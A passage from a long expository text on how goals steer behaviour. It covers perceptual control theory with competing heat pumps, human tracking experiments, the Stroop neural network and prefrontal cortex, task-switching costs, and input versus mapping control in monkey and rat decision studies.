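p = 50(20 − p) + 50(24 − p)

This gives p = 2,200/101, or about 21.8 degrees. The first pump's output is about −89 and the second's is about +111, so the first cancels most of the second's output. A single pump with a gain of 100 and a reference value of 22 would produce the same temperature with an output of about 21.8.

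Neither pump reaches its target. If both gains rise to 500, the temperature barely changes, but the outputs grow to −989 and +1,011. If only the second pump's gain rises, to 200, the room settles at 23.1. Raising one pump's gain therefore brings the room closer to that pump's target, but raising both mostly wastes energy. Pumps that accumulated their errors would be worse still, because they would hold the room at 22 while their outputs grew further apart, until one of them reached its limit.

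Real machines have such limits. Suppose neither pump can heat or cool by more than 50 degrees. When it is 22 degrees outside, one pump heats and the other cools, both at full power, and the room stays at 22. If the outdoor temperature rises to 22.8, so does the room's. Whenever it is between 21 and 23 degrees outside, both pumps run at full power and the room is the same temperature as if both were off. Outside that range, one of the pumps can reduce its power and regain some control.

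The same can happen to a system with two masters if each sets a reference value for the same variable. The result may look like a reasonable compromise, and someone who watched only the temperature could conclude that the system had a single goal of about 22 degrees. The conflict shows up in the effort, so it makes sense to monitor the outputs too. The masters should also settle their disagreement before it reaches the loops. If a higher level set both reference values to 22, the room would still be at 21.8, but each pump would contribute only 10.9 degrees. Averaging does not always work, however. A car that steers midway between the motorway and the exit will hit the barrier, so in such a case the higher level has to choose one target and drop the other.

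### Evidence from tracking experiments

Most of the evidence for perceptual control theory comes from tracking tasks. In the simplest of Powers's experiments, a practised volunteer used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots. A computer added a slow random disturbance to the bar's position, which therefore followed the same equation as the room temperature, p = o + d. The volunteer could see the bar but not the disturbance. In one-minute runs, the bar typically stayed within about 2% of the screen's full scale. Powers estimated the loop gain at 30 or more, which corresponds to an error of at most about 3%.

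The handle's position mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation usually above .99 in size, but its correlation with the bar's position was normally below .1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that drove the handle would probably have ruled out the bar, although the disturbance could affect the volunteer only through the bar. When Powers asked people to move the bar in a steady rhythm instead, the disturbance made their hand movements irregular, but the bar kept its rhythm on the screen.

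Powers also argued that, in a good loop, the way behaviour depends on a disturbance reflects the environment more than the organism. He called this a behavioural illusion. In the heated room, each degree of cooling outside raises the heater's output by G/(1 + G) degrees, which is 0.98 for a gain of 50 and 0.998 for a gain of 500. A tenfold difference in the controller's gain therefore barely changes how the output responds. If the heater's effect on the room were halved, however, the output would have to roughly double. Powers tested this by making the computer distort the handle's effect on the bar. People's hand movements changed to match the distortion, and most people noticed nothing.

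These results strongly suggest that people use feedback when they track, but a single loop is enough to explain them. Another experiment comes closer to showing the effect of a higher-level goal. Independent disturbances moved four bars on a display, and the same handle moved two of them one way and two the other. Volunteers could hold any one bar steady while the other three wandered. Covering the chosen bar ended their control of it, but covering the others made no difference. They could also hold more abstract quantities steady, such as the distance between two bars or the alignment of three. The display and the handle were the same each time, so something inside the volunteer must have determined both which quantity to control and where to hold it. Choosing the quantity resembles input control, while choosing where to hold it sets a target.

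Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) fitted the model to individual people in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*. They had 20 adults follow a moving target with a joystick. Their model's four adjustable numbers are the gain, the delay, the reference value and a leak that gradually drains the accumulated output. They fitted it to 15 one-minute runs per person and then simulated new runs. The simulated cursor differed from the real one by an average of 2.05% of the target's range on the same day and 1.82% a week later. Models fitted to other people did almost as well, with errors of 2.11% and 1.91%. The difference was statistically significant, but so small that one person's model seems nearly interchangeable with another's.

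The small errors are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Parker and colleagues chose a difficulty at which each person's tracking error was below 3%. A model that placed the cursor on the target would therefore have been wrong by roughly 3%, compared with about 2% for the fitted loop. They also cite two earlier studies in which simulated and real movements correlated at .98, after one year in five people and after five years in one person, who was the study's author. These correlations call for the same caution, because any two accurate trackers of the same target will correlate highly.

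The fitted reference values varied between people and often differed from zero. Supporters of the theory take this as evidence of a goal inside the person, but a nonzero value could equally well reflect a bias in perception. The model's error depends only on the difference between the reference value and the perceived gap between cursor and target, so someone who aims 2 pixels too high and someone who sees the cursor 2 pixels too low will produce the same data.

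A single loop with a delay also has trouble explaining why people lag behind unpredictable targets but barely lag behind targets that move in a regular wave. Many researchers conclude that the brain predicts the target's path. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, propose instead that people see a moving target slightly ahead of where it was when its light reached the eye. If a target moves at 10 cm per second and the delay is 0.2 seconds, a shift of 2 cm would cancel the lag. The loop would then need no model of the target's path, although the shift is a simple form of prediction.

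### Are the higher levels real?

The experiments on a single loop do not show whether the mind contains a hierarchy of them. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested for a hierarchy with an animation of circles and squares that moved around a ring and changed in size. At random times the shape, the direction of motion or the order of sizes changed, and pressing a button changed it back. Sixteen students tried to keep one of these three features in a given state while the animation ran at 50 to 450 milliseconds per frame. Powers's theory places shape on the lowest of the three levels and order on the highest.

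At the fastest rate, the students controlled shape better than motion and motion better than order. Control of motion improved when the frames slowed to 100 and then 200 milliseconds, but control of order improved significantly only at 450. The response was always the same button press, so the time needed to prepare a more complex movement cannot explain the differences. Marken and colleagues conclude that the time needed to perceive a feature limits how fast people can control it. They excluded two students who scored below chance on several trials, leaving 14 in the analysis.

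The result supports a hierarchy of perceptions but provides little evidence about a hierarchy of goals. Almost any theory would predict that people take longer to notice a change in a sequence than a change in shape. In the model that Marken and colleagues use, all three loops operate the button directly and none sets a reference value for another, so the experiment does not test the central claim about how higher levels act on lower ones.

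Critics have the most doubts about the top of the hierarchy, where Powers placed principles and other abstractions. One can easily redescribe a generous woman as controlling her perception of her own generosity. The theory then predicts that if a new rule stops her donating money, she will compensate, perhaps by volunteering. If she does not, its defenders can reply that she was controlling her reputation instead. The redescription has content only if someone specifies the variable, its reference value and the disturbance in advance, as Powers did with the bars on the screen. Such tests have worked well for positions and distances, but principles have little comparable evidence.

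It is also unclear how a hierarchy acquires its reference values. Higher loops can set those of lower loops, but the highest loops have nothing above them. Powers proposed a process called reorganisation to solve this. When some vital quantity, such as blood sugar, stays too far from an inherited reference value, the hierarchy changes at random until the error shrinks. This explains in principle how useful loops could arise without a designer. However, random changes search a large system slowly, and they can easily connect a higher loop to a lower one with the wrong sign, so that every correction makes the error worse. Up to 2020, the tracking studies that simulated people with Powers's model had 53 participants in total, and none of the studies modelled reorganisation.

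Albus points out that designers, programmers and operators usually define a machine's ultimate goals. People therefore usually set the top reference values, but the machine may learn the intermediate ones itself. If it does, its operators may have to find those values inside the machine before they can replace them.

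## The Stroop task: choosing which learned mapping is used

A thermostat has only one response to an error, and its target determines how long that response lasts. People often know several responses to the same stimulus, so a goal also has to determine which one they give. The standard demonstration is a task that the psychologist John Ridley Stroop described in 1935. A volunteer sees a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN printed in red, and is told either to read the word aloud or to name the ink colour. The correct answer is "green" under the first instruction and "red" under the second. The stimulus is the same in both cases, so the instruction must change which of two learned mappings produces the answer.

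People can follow either instruction, but they find one much easier. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give these typical reaction times from earlier experiments:

| Task | Neutral stimulus | Word and ink conflict | Word and ink agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the word | 350–450 ms | about the same | about the same |
| Name the ink | 550–650 ms | about 100 ms slower | 20–50 ms faster |

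One explanation is that reading is faster than naming colours, so the word reaches the response stage first and interferes with naming the colour. If so, the colour should interfere with reading when it appears first. Glaser and Glaser tested this in 1982 by showing the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still had no effect on reading.

Another explanation is that reading is automatic and needs no attention, while colour naming is controlled and does. In 1988, MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, the colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the colour. By the usual criteria, colour naming was now the automatic process. Since colour naming can look controlled next to reading and automatic next to shape naming, whether a skill looks automatic probably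 depends on how it compares with the skill it competes with.

### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a neural network in which reading and colour naming work in the same way and differ only in strength. Each task has its own pathway from two input units (red and green) through two intermediate units to two output units, which both pathways share. They trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, which gave the word pathway stronger connections. They never presented a word and a colour together during training.

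Two further units represent the goal. One connects to the intermediate units of the colour pathway and the other to those of the word pathway. Each task unit affects all the intermediate units in its pathway equally, so it carries no information about which colour or word is present.

An intermediate unit adds up its inputs to get a net input, n. Its activation is the logistic function of n, a = 1/(1 + e^(−n)), an S-shaped curve with a slope of a(1 − a). Every intermediate unit has a resting bias of −4, and an active task unit adds 4 to the net input of each unit in its own pathway. When the task is to name the ink, the colour units therefore start with a net input of 0 and the word units with −4.

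At a net input of 0, the formula gives an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25, although Cohen and colleagues describe the slope there as approximately 1. At −4, the activation and the slope are both about 0.018. A small signal therefore has about 14 times as much effect in the selected pathway as in the other.

The network's actual signals are not small. After training, a word adds 2.63 to the intermediate unit it excites, and an ink colour adds 2.20. Signals of this size push a unit out of the flat part of the curve, so the task unit makes less difference:

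| Signal | Rise in activation if selected | Rise if not selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small signal (0.1) | 0.025 | 0.0019 | 13.5 |
| Ink colour (2.20) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Word (2.63) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 2.3 |

When the task is to name the ink, the ink raises the activation of its intermediate unit by 0.40, but the word still raises its own unit's by 0.18. When the task is to read, the word raises its unit's activation by 0.43 and the ink by only 0.12. The connections from the intermediate units to the output units are also stronger in the word pathway, which further favours the word. During colour naming, the word slows the answer but does not determine it. If neither task unit is active, both pathways rest at −4 and the network reads the word.

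The curve also helps explain why a conflicting word slows people more than a matching word speeds them up. Suppose the correct output unit has a net input of 2, and the word adds or subtracts 1. A matching word raises the activation from 0.88 to 0.95, while a conflicting one lowers it to 0.73. The loss is about twice the gain because the unit is close to its maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues had chosen the logistic function for other reasons, so this result supports the model.

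The network fits other results less well. When people see the word more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, it hardly interferes, but in the network it interferes more than usual. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people get used to the word, a process the network lacks. They also adjusted the resting bias to fit different experiments, using −4.9 where the word and the colour appeared in separate places. The size of the interference is therefore partly fitted to the data, and the main evidence for the model is the pattern of effects across tasks.

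The same mechanism can provide output control. In an experiment by Dunbar, people named pictures of five animals, each with a word printed on it. They took 657 milliseconds without a conflicting word, 781 when the word named another of the five animals and 748 when it named an animal that was never a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues reproduced this difference by giving the output units for animals that were never correct answers a bias of −0.1, which produced simulated times of 664, 777 and 750 milliseconds. The bias resembles Broadbent's pigeonholing because it makes some answers harder to give but does not rule them out.

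### Practice changes which task needs help

MacLeod and Dunbar's volunteers kept naming shapes for 20 days. After five days, shapes and colours interfered with each other. By the end, shapes interfered strongly with naming colours, but colours had much less effect on naming shapes.

Cohen and colleagues added an untrained shape pathway to their network and gave it the same number of trials per shape. The interference reversed in the network too, once the shape pathway had become stronger than the colour pathway. After five days' worth of trials, however, the two tasks interfered with each other much less in the network than in people.

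The network was also far too slow at naming shapes early in training. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by adding a slower, indirect pathway whose connections they set by hand. This pathway represented the tricks people use before they have learned a direct response, such as remembering "orange" because a shape looks like Florida. The need for it shows a limit of control by selecting a mapping, since a task unit can only strengthen a pathway that already exists.

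The goal affects even strong pathways. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the activity of the task unit for reading, the network read more slowly, though reading needed less support from its task unit than colour naming did. Colour naming needed more support when it competed with a word than when it competed with a newly learned shape. Automatic behaviour in this model is therefore a matter of degree, and practice can make a response harder to override but not impossible to control.

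### Where the bias might come from in the brain

The task units may correspond to neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's frontal lobes. In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) argue that these neurons represent a goal by staying active for as long as it applies. According to their guided activation theory, the neurons' activity biases competition elsewhere in the brain so that signals flow along the pathways the task requires.

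Miller and Cohen give the example of a pedestrian who normally looks left before crossing a street. In England she must look right, and she can do so as long as activity in her prefrontal cortex keeps in mind where she is. If that activity fades, she will probably look left again. With enough practice, the pathway for looking right becomes strong enough to work without the prefrontal cortex.

They compare the prefrontal cortex to the operator of railway switches. The trains do not pass through the operator's hut and need no operator when the track is clear. Similarly, the pathway from a word to speech does not run through the prefrontal cortex, which only influences the activity along it. Just as throwing a switch is quicker than laying new track, changing the goal by changing a pattern of activity is much quicker than changing the connections between neurons.

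In the theory, the same kind of bias that selects a mapping can also favour a feature of the scene, a memory or an action, depending on where in the brain it arrives. Recordings from monkeys' brains can help answer the separate question of whether a rule filters the inputs or changes how a later circuit uses them.

Some of the evidence for the theory is only correlational. Asaad and colleagues trained monkeys to apply three rules to the same cues, and over half of the neurons they recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex responded differently depending on the rule. This shows that the region carries information about the rule, but its neurons might only reflect a choice of rule that took effect elsewhere.

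Tomita and colleagues provided stronger evidence by cutting connections in monkeys' brains. They separated the visual areas of the two hemispheres, so each side received only half of the scene, but left the prefrontal areas connected. A monkey saw a cue and had to recall the object that went with it. Neurons on the side that could not receive the cue still responded according to the recalled object, after a delay. When the researchers also cut the prefrontal connection, this activity disappeared and the monkeys performed worse. The prefrontal cortex can therefore influence what visual areas retrieve, although in this experiment it also had to carry information between the hemispheres, which is more than choosing between mappings.

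### What prefrontal damage does

If the prefrontal cortex supplies the bias, people with damage there should keep their skills but use them at the wrong time. Many patients fit this description. They have trouble naming ink colours when the word spells a different colour, especially if the instructions change often. One patient knew every step of making coffee but stirred it before adding the cream.

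The Wisconsin card sorting test, which doctors use to assess such patients, closely resembles the parcel sorter. People sort cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols on them, and the rule changes from time to time. Patients with prefrontal damage learn the first rule with little difficulty but keep using it after the rule changes.

In the most dramatic cases, the surroundings seem to determine what a patient does. LibreTexts' *Introduction* to a textbook chapter on executive function describes a man with prefrontal damage who visited a researcher's home. When he saw the bed, he undressed, took off his toupee, got in and prepared to sleep. Neurologists call this environmental dependency syndrome. Healthy people have milder lapses, such as brushing their teeth a second time because they saw the toothbrush.

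The man in the bed behaved like the Stroop network with no active task unit, in which the strongest available response wins. Failure at card sorting is harder to explain this way. Sorting by colour is not a lifelong habit like reading, so the patient may still have an active goal but be unable to replace it. Miller and Cohen recognise that prefrontal damage can leave people stuck on an old rule or make them too easily distracted. A healthy system has to keep its goal when irrelevant events occur and let relevant ones change it. The Stroop network does not have to do this, because the experimenter sets its task units by hand.

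Damage to a region shows that a behaviour depends on it, but not what the region contributes. The same patients might have lost a system that inhibits habits directly. Miller and Cohen think no such system is necessary, since a boosted pathway will suppress its competitors through local competition. Errors on the Stroop task are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The cost of changing task

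Healthy people also have some trouble changing rules. Since Arthur Jersild's experiments in 1927, psychologists have measured this by asking people to alternate between simple tasks. The switch cost is the extra time people take when the task differs from the previous one. It varies widely, but in a 2003 review Stephen Monsell gave 200 milliseconds on top of a 500-millisecond baseline as an example of a substantial switch cost. People also make more errors after a switch.

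Cohen and colleagues set the task unit and let the network settle before each stimulus, as if people had already finished preparing, so they did not simulate switching between tasks. Because a unit's net input changes gradually, a stimulus that arrived too soon after a switch would be processed before the network had settled on the new task. Suppose that each unit's net input moves a tenth of the remaining distance to its new resting value in every cycle. Ten cycles after a switch, the net input to units in the newly selected pathway has risen from −4 to −1.4, but in the old pathway it has fallen only from 0 to −2.6. A small signal then has about 2.5 times as much effect in the new pathway as in the old one, compared with 14 times once the network has settled.

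This would explain a cost that disappears with enough preparation, but some cost usually remains even with ample warning. One explanation is that the previous goal lingers. A weak task such as colour naming needs a strong goal, so it should be harder to leave than reading. Another is that people suppress a task when they leave it. Mayr and Keele found in 2000 that people respond more slowly when they return to a task after a single intervening one (A, B, A) than when they come to it after two others (C, B, A). The Stroop network cannot account for this, because an abandoned pathway simply returns to −4.

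The switch cost may not always measure a change of goal. In many experiments, a cue before each stimulus indicates the task, so the cue changes whenever the task does. In 2003, Gordon Logan and Claus Bundesen used two cues for each task, so they could change the cue without changing the task. Changing the cue slowed people considerably, and changing the task as well made little further difference. People might have learned a single response to each combination of cue and stimulus. The goal would then be part of a longer input (x, g) to a fixed mapping, which is the redescription that currying allows. This doubt applies less to experiments in which people follow a memorised order of tasks.

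### Is the goal only an unexplained switch?

In the Stroop network, the experimenter turns on the unit for colour naming. The psychologist Bernhard Hommel argues in *GOALIATH* (2022) that computational models leave out the most important part of the explanation, because they reduce goals to instructions or switches that "somehow 'know'" when to activate a ready-made set of task settings. His examples are Logan and Gordon's theory and a model by Cooper and Shallice, but the task units of Cohen and colleagues seem open to the same objection.

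Hommel also doubts that goal-directed behaviour requires a distinct inner goal. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched geometric shapes move around a screen and made up stories about what the shapes wanted. Psychologists may make the same mistake when they infer an inner goal from purposeful behaviour and then use it to explain that behaviour. Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles show that behaviour that looks purposeful may need only a simple mechanism. They consist of a few parts wired to sensors, yet an observer would readily attribute preferences and emotions to them.

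Hommel replaces the switch with selection criteria. He assumes that people store each action with its perceived effects in an "event file". Several criteria are active at once, including biological drives, acquired needs such as achievement, and instructions. The criteria activate event files whose effects match them. These files compete, and the one that best matches the criteria overall determines the action.

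Suppose a volunteer in a Stroop experiment wants to follow the instructions, with a weight of 5, and to finish quickly, with a weight of 3. Naming the ink color follows the instructions and reading the word is quicker, so the volunteer names the color. If boredom reduces the weight on following the instructions to 2, the volunteer reads the word instead, despite remembering the instructions. For the network to produce the same lapse, its task unit would have to become less active, and nothing in the network explains why it would.

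Cohen and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to explain how people choose a task. They assume that another part of the brain interprets the instructions, and they model only what happens next. Their account is not circular, because the network produces effects that do not follow from the word "goal" alone, such as the reversal of interference with practice. The task units are also ordinary units, with the same kind of connections as the rest of the network. This makes switching between tasks less mysterious, but does not explain what activates the task units.

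Later work fills part of the gap. One proposal is that the brain monitors conflict between pathways and increases control when conflict is high. This feedback would adjust the strength of the bias but would not determine which task to favour. Miller and Cohen suggest that the brain also learns from reward when to replace one goal with another, so no little person is needed to make the decision. *The Basics of Cognitive Control* (Cohen, 2017) still lists how to select the right control representation among the problems researchers are working on, so Hommel's main complaint remains partly justified.

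Hommel's own theory raises a similar question, because something has to turn the experimenter's words into a criterion and give it a weight. Its main advantage is that it allows several goals at once, whereas the Stroop simulations use one task at a time. If he is right, a new instruction adds one criterion to those already active, and behaviour changes only if the new criterion outweighs the others.

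## Decisions under changing rules: telling input control from mapping control

In the Stroop network, each task has its own pathway, and the goal strengthens one of them. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex are harder to sort by task, because many respond to several features of a task at once. To find out where a goal acts, experimenters therefore use a stimulus with two features and a cue for which one to judge. They then look for signs that the brain has either filtered out the irrelevant feature or applied a different rule to it.

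### Monkeys that judged motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving, coloured dots for 750 milliseconds. In one context, the monkeys had to judge which way most of the dots were moving, and in the other, which colour was more common. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated the context. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Their choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

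Mante and colleagues recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. They obtained responses from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in the two monkeys, mostly in separate sessions, and combined each monkey's responses into one artificial population. The population's activity is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the point moves as the activity changes. Mante and colleagues looked for the directions in this space that best reflected the monkey's choice, the motion of the dots and their colour.

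Strong irrelevant motion moved the point further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, although only the relevant motion had much influence on the choice. If the brain had filtered out irrelevant motion early, that motion should hardly have moved the point. The signals were somewhat weaker when irrelevant, but the reduction seemed far too small to explain the behaviour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method of analysis and also found both relevant and irrelevant information in prefrontal cortex. In one of Mante and colleagues' two monkeys, however, the colour signal closely resembled the choice signal, as early filtering would predict, and the researchers could neither accept nor reject that explanation.

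The axes also pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts. This seemed to rule out the idea that motion influences the choice because its axis turns towards the choice axis when motion matters. Mante and colleagues therefore had to explain how the same input could move the population along the choice axis in one context but not in the other.

### How a circuit can ignore an input it receives

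They found a candidate by training a recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another, to do the monkeys' task. They trained it only to give the right answer, without specifying how. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, but its motion and colour signals lasted until the dots disappeared, while the monkeys' faded earlier.

In each context, the trained network had a row of resting states, known as a line attractor. The network's position along this line recorded the evidence so far. A brief pulse of evidence pushed the network off the line. Feedback then brought it back to a point that depended on the context.

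Close to a resting state, the activity changes approximately as dr/dt = Mr, where r is the displacement from that state and the matrix M describes the feedback. Split r into components along the eigenvectors of M, which are patterns that keep their shape and only grow or shrink. Component j changes in proportion to e^(λ_j t), where λ_j is its eigenvalue. The component along the line lasts because its eigenvalue is zero, while the others fade because their eigenvalues have negative real parts. A pulse that displaces the activity by i therefore has a lasting effect equal to the size of its component along the line, which is the dot product s·i. The vector s, called the selection vector, need not point along the line, because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other.

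Suppose there are only two neurons, and a pulse of motion evidence raises the activity of the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, so i = (0.8, 0.6). When motion is relevant, s = (1, 0), and the pulse moves the decision by 0.8. If the colour context changes s to (−0.6, 0.8), the effect is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. This is mapping control, because the pulse arrives at full strength in both contexts and only its effect on the decision changes.

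The context could instead leave s at (1, 0) and change i to (0, 0.6). The effect again falls from 0.8 to 0, so the behaviour is the same, but the cause is now input control. The second neuron still responds fully to the irrelevant pulse, so an experimenter recording from it might wrongly conclude that the context had not changed the input. The recording would show that the irrelevant feature had reached the circuit, which rules out a complete filter but not input control.

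In a large population, the necessary change in the input can be very hard to see. Suppose a pulse displaces the activity by a vector of length 10, of which only 0.8 lies along a selection vector of length 1. Removing that component would end the pulse's effect on the decision but would shorten the displacement by only 0.3% and turn it by less than 5 degrees.

### Dividing the effect between inputs and mapping

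Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derived a formula for how much each kind of control contributes. A feature must move the decision more when it is relevant than when it is not, so the difference between s·i in the two contexts must be positive. Let s̄ and ī be the averages of s and i over the two contexts, and let Δs and Δi be their values when the feature is relevant minus their values when it is irrelevant. The relevant values are then s̄ + Δs/2 and ī + Δi/2, and the irrelevant ones are s̄ − Δs/2 and ī − Δi/2. Multiplying out and subtracting gives

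Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The first term is input control, which Pagan and colleagues call input modulation, and the second is mapping control, which they call selection vector modulation. When only the selection vector changes in the two-neuron example, Δi is zero and Δs is (1.6, −0.8), so the second term accounts for the whole difference of 0.8. When only the input changes, Δs is zero and Δi is (0.8, 0), so the first term accounts for it. If both change, the formula divides their joint effect equally between the terms by convention.

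Pagan and colleagues then split the first term by dividing Δi into a part parallel to the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part, direct input modulation, affects the position on the choice axis as soon as the pulse arrives. The perpendicular part, indirect input modulation, affects it only as the activity settles back onto the line.

The two-neuron example shows why. A state already on the line must not move in either context, so both selection vectors must give the same result for any point on the line. The vectors (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) do this only if the line runs in the direction (1, 2). Measured in multiples of (1, 2), the position along the line is 0.4 immediately after the pulse (0.8, 0.6). It then rises to 0.8 if s = (1, 0) and falls to 0 if s = (−0.6, 0.8).

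The next table compares four ways to make an irrelevant pulse ineffective. In every case, the relevant pulse is (0.8, 0.6) with s = (1, 0), and the gap is the difference in position between the two contexts.

| What the context changes | Irrelevant pulse | s when irrelevant | Gap immediately after the pulse | Gap after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |
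| Input, indirectly | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input, directly | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Input, both ways | (0, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.8 |

An immediate gap is therefore a sign of input control. A gap that grows from zero could come from mapping control or from an indirect change in the input. If activity away from the line fades at the same rate in both cases, the first two rows of the table have the same gap at every moment.

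### Why the monkey recordings could not settle the question

Mante and colleagues concluded that their trained network worked by changing its selection vector, but their method could not have detected a change in the input vector, i. They described the network by the net input to each unit, before the nonlinear function that turns it into the unit's activity. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) shows that a pulse always has the same i in this description. If one describes the same network by its units' activity, i depends on each unit's gain, which the context can alter.

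Suppose a relay unit passes each pulse to a second unit, which adds the pulses up, and the context sets the relay's gain to 0.8 or 0.2. If we describe the system by its activity, the pulse changes from (0.8, 0) to (0.2, 0) and the selection vector stays at (1, 1), which is input control. If we describe it by its net input, the pulse is always (1, 0) and the selection vector changes from (0.8, 1) to (0.2, 1), which is mapping control. Both descriptions correctly predict that the pulse moves the decision by 0.8 or 0.2. This is the problem of redescription again, but here we have a practical reason to prefer activity, which corresponds more closely to the firing rates that electrodes measure.

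Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis, in terms of activity, on 1,000 trained networks. Most of them still relied mainly on changing the selection vector, so the original conclusion about trained networks held. But Pagan and colleagues also built networks with every mixture of the three components. All of these could do the task, and their activity looked much like the animals' when averaged over trials in the usual way. The resemblance between the monkeys and the trained network is therefore little evidence that they share a mechanism.

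Training's tendency to produce one kind of solution may also depend on how the networks are initialized. According to the 2023 review *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, simple feed-forward networks trained on this kind of task reach one of two types of solution, depending on their initial weights.

### Rats that judged location or pitch

To measure the gap after a single pulse, Pagan and colleagues needed evidence that came in separate pieces at known times. They trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of brief tones, at an average of 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either high or low. In some blocks of trials, the rats had to turn towards the side with more tones. In others, they had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. Most rats learned the task in two to five months, and they switched within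 four trials of a rule change.

The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats. As in the monkeys, the irrelevant feature was clearly present in the population's activity, and the choice axis hardly changed between contexts, with an average angle of 1.6 degrees between the two axes.

All the rats performed well, but the gap after a tone appeared almost immediately in some cases and grew gradually in others. A rat's result for location did not predict its result for pitch, so the mechanism seems to vary with the feature as well as with the individual.

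These differences should also affect behaviour. Suppose the gap grows from zero towards 0.8, covering half the remaining distance every 100 milliseconds. A tone heard 300 milliseconds before the rat commits to a choice will have a gap of 0.7, but one heard 50 milliseconds before will have a gap of only 0.23. The rat will therefore give late tones nearly the same weight whether or not they are relevant. If the gap appears immediately, it will be as large for late tones as for early ones. With a slow mechanism, irrelevant evidence can still influence the choice if it arrives just before the decision.

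Pagan and colleagues found that, as predicted, the faster the gap appeared in a rat's neurons, the less the effect of context on its choices declined towards the end of the tones. The correlation was −0.73 across the seven rats and two features (negative because the neural gap grows after a tone, while the behavioural one shrinks as the decision approaches). They used tones from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so chance patterns in the tones could not have produced the correlation. The evidence is limited, with 14 data points from seven animals. For each feature alone, the correlation was −0.71, with a p-value reported only as below 0.1.

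### What remains uncertain

The experiment provides good evidence that animals with similar performance can differ in how quickly context affects their decisions. It does not show that some rats filter their inputs while others change how they use them. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate changes in the selection vector from changes in the input, because they could not measure the selection vector. A rat with a gradual gap might use either mechanism. Even an immediate gap could come from feedback within the circuit that is too fast for their measurements to detect, although they think this is unlikely in most rats. The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *New Nature publication from the Pagan Lab*, suggests that doctors might one day tailor treatments for cognitive impairment to a person's way of processing information. That would require evidence from people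 and a way to identify the mechanism in each patient.

Input control, as the formula defines it, can involve filtering outside or inside the decision circuit. The vector i describes how a pulse changes activity within the circuit, so it can change because earlier sensory areas respond differently, because the connection from them changes, or because the circuit's own neurons change their gain. Pagan and colleagues cite several studies that support early filtering and several that oppose it, and suggest that whether it occurs may vary between tasks and individuals. Their division into three parts assumes a stable choice axis, but a study of monkeys' parietal cortex found that the axis rotated between contexts, which would require a fourth term.

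Later analyses have confirmed that the two mechanisms are hard to separate. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to recordings from monkeys. The context changed the feedback within the prefrontal cortex in one model and subtly changed the inputs in the other, and both models fitted equally well. The original study had rejected only particular models, such as early filtering, and had allowed that the brain may use several selection mechanisms.

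In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) started with networks whose connection matrix has rank one, so the units can feed back only a single pattern of activity. One fixed set of weights determines how strongly the current activity drives that pattern, and the selection vector always points in the direction of those weights. Such a network can therefore do the task only by input control. Even so, irrelevant evidence remained clearly visible in its activity. They then built a rank-three network that used only mapping control, and used it to identify signs of a changing selection vector in single neurons and whole populations. Because these signs come from models, experimenters still have to test how reliable they are in animals.

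*Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks* (Chang, 2025) uses the task to study how such differences develop during learning. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses ten networks trained on a version of the monkeys' task as a test case for finding modules, which are groups of units that work together.

Pagan and colleagues suggest recording many neurons at once and estimating the selection vector from how their activity evolves. A more direct test would be to impose the same pattern of activity in both contexts, as in the interchange interventions used on artificial networks. If an experimenter forced the two neurons in the example to respond to an irrelevant pulse with (0.8, 0.6), the decision would move by 0.8 under input control and not at all under mapping control. This is easy in an artificial network, but in an animal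 it would require precise control over many neurons without disturbing the activity that represents the context.

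## Steering in the brain: reward, look-ahead and explicit goals

In these experiments, a cue showed the monkeys and rats which feature to judge. Outside the laboratory there is often no cue, so the brain has to determine what a person pursues. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI safety, distinguishes three ways in which human brains steer behaviour. Past rewards can train habits, people can look ahead and choose between imagined outcomes based on the rewards they predict, and they can adopt an explicit goal and derive a plan from it. Habits and look-ahead both rely on a critic, the part of a learning system that estimates how much future reward a state or action will bring.

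### Habits

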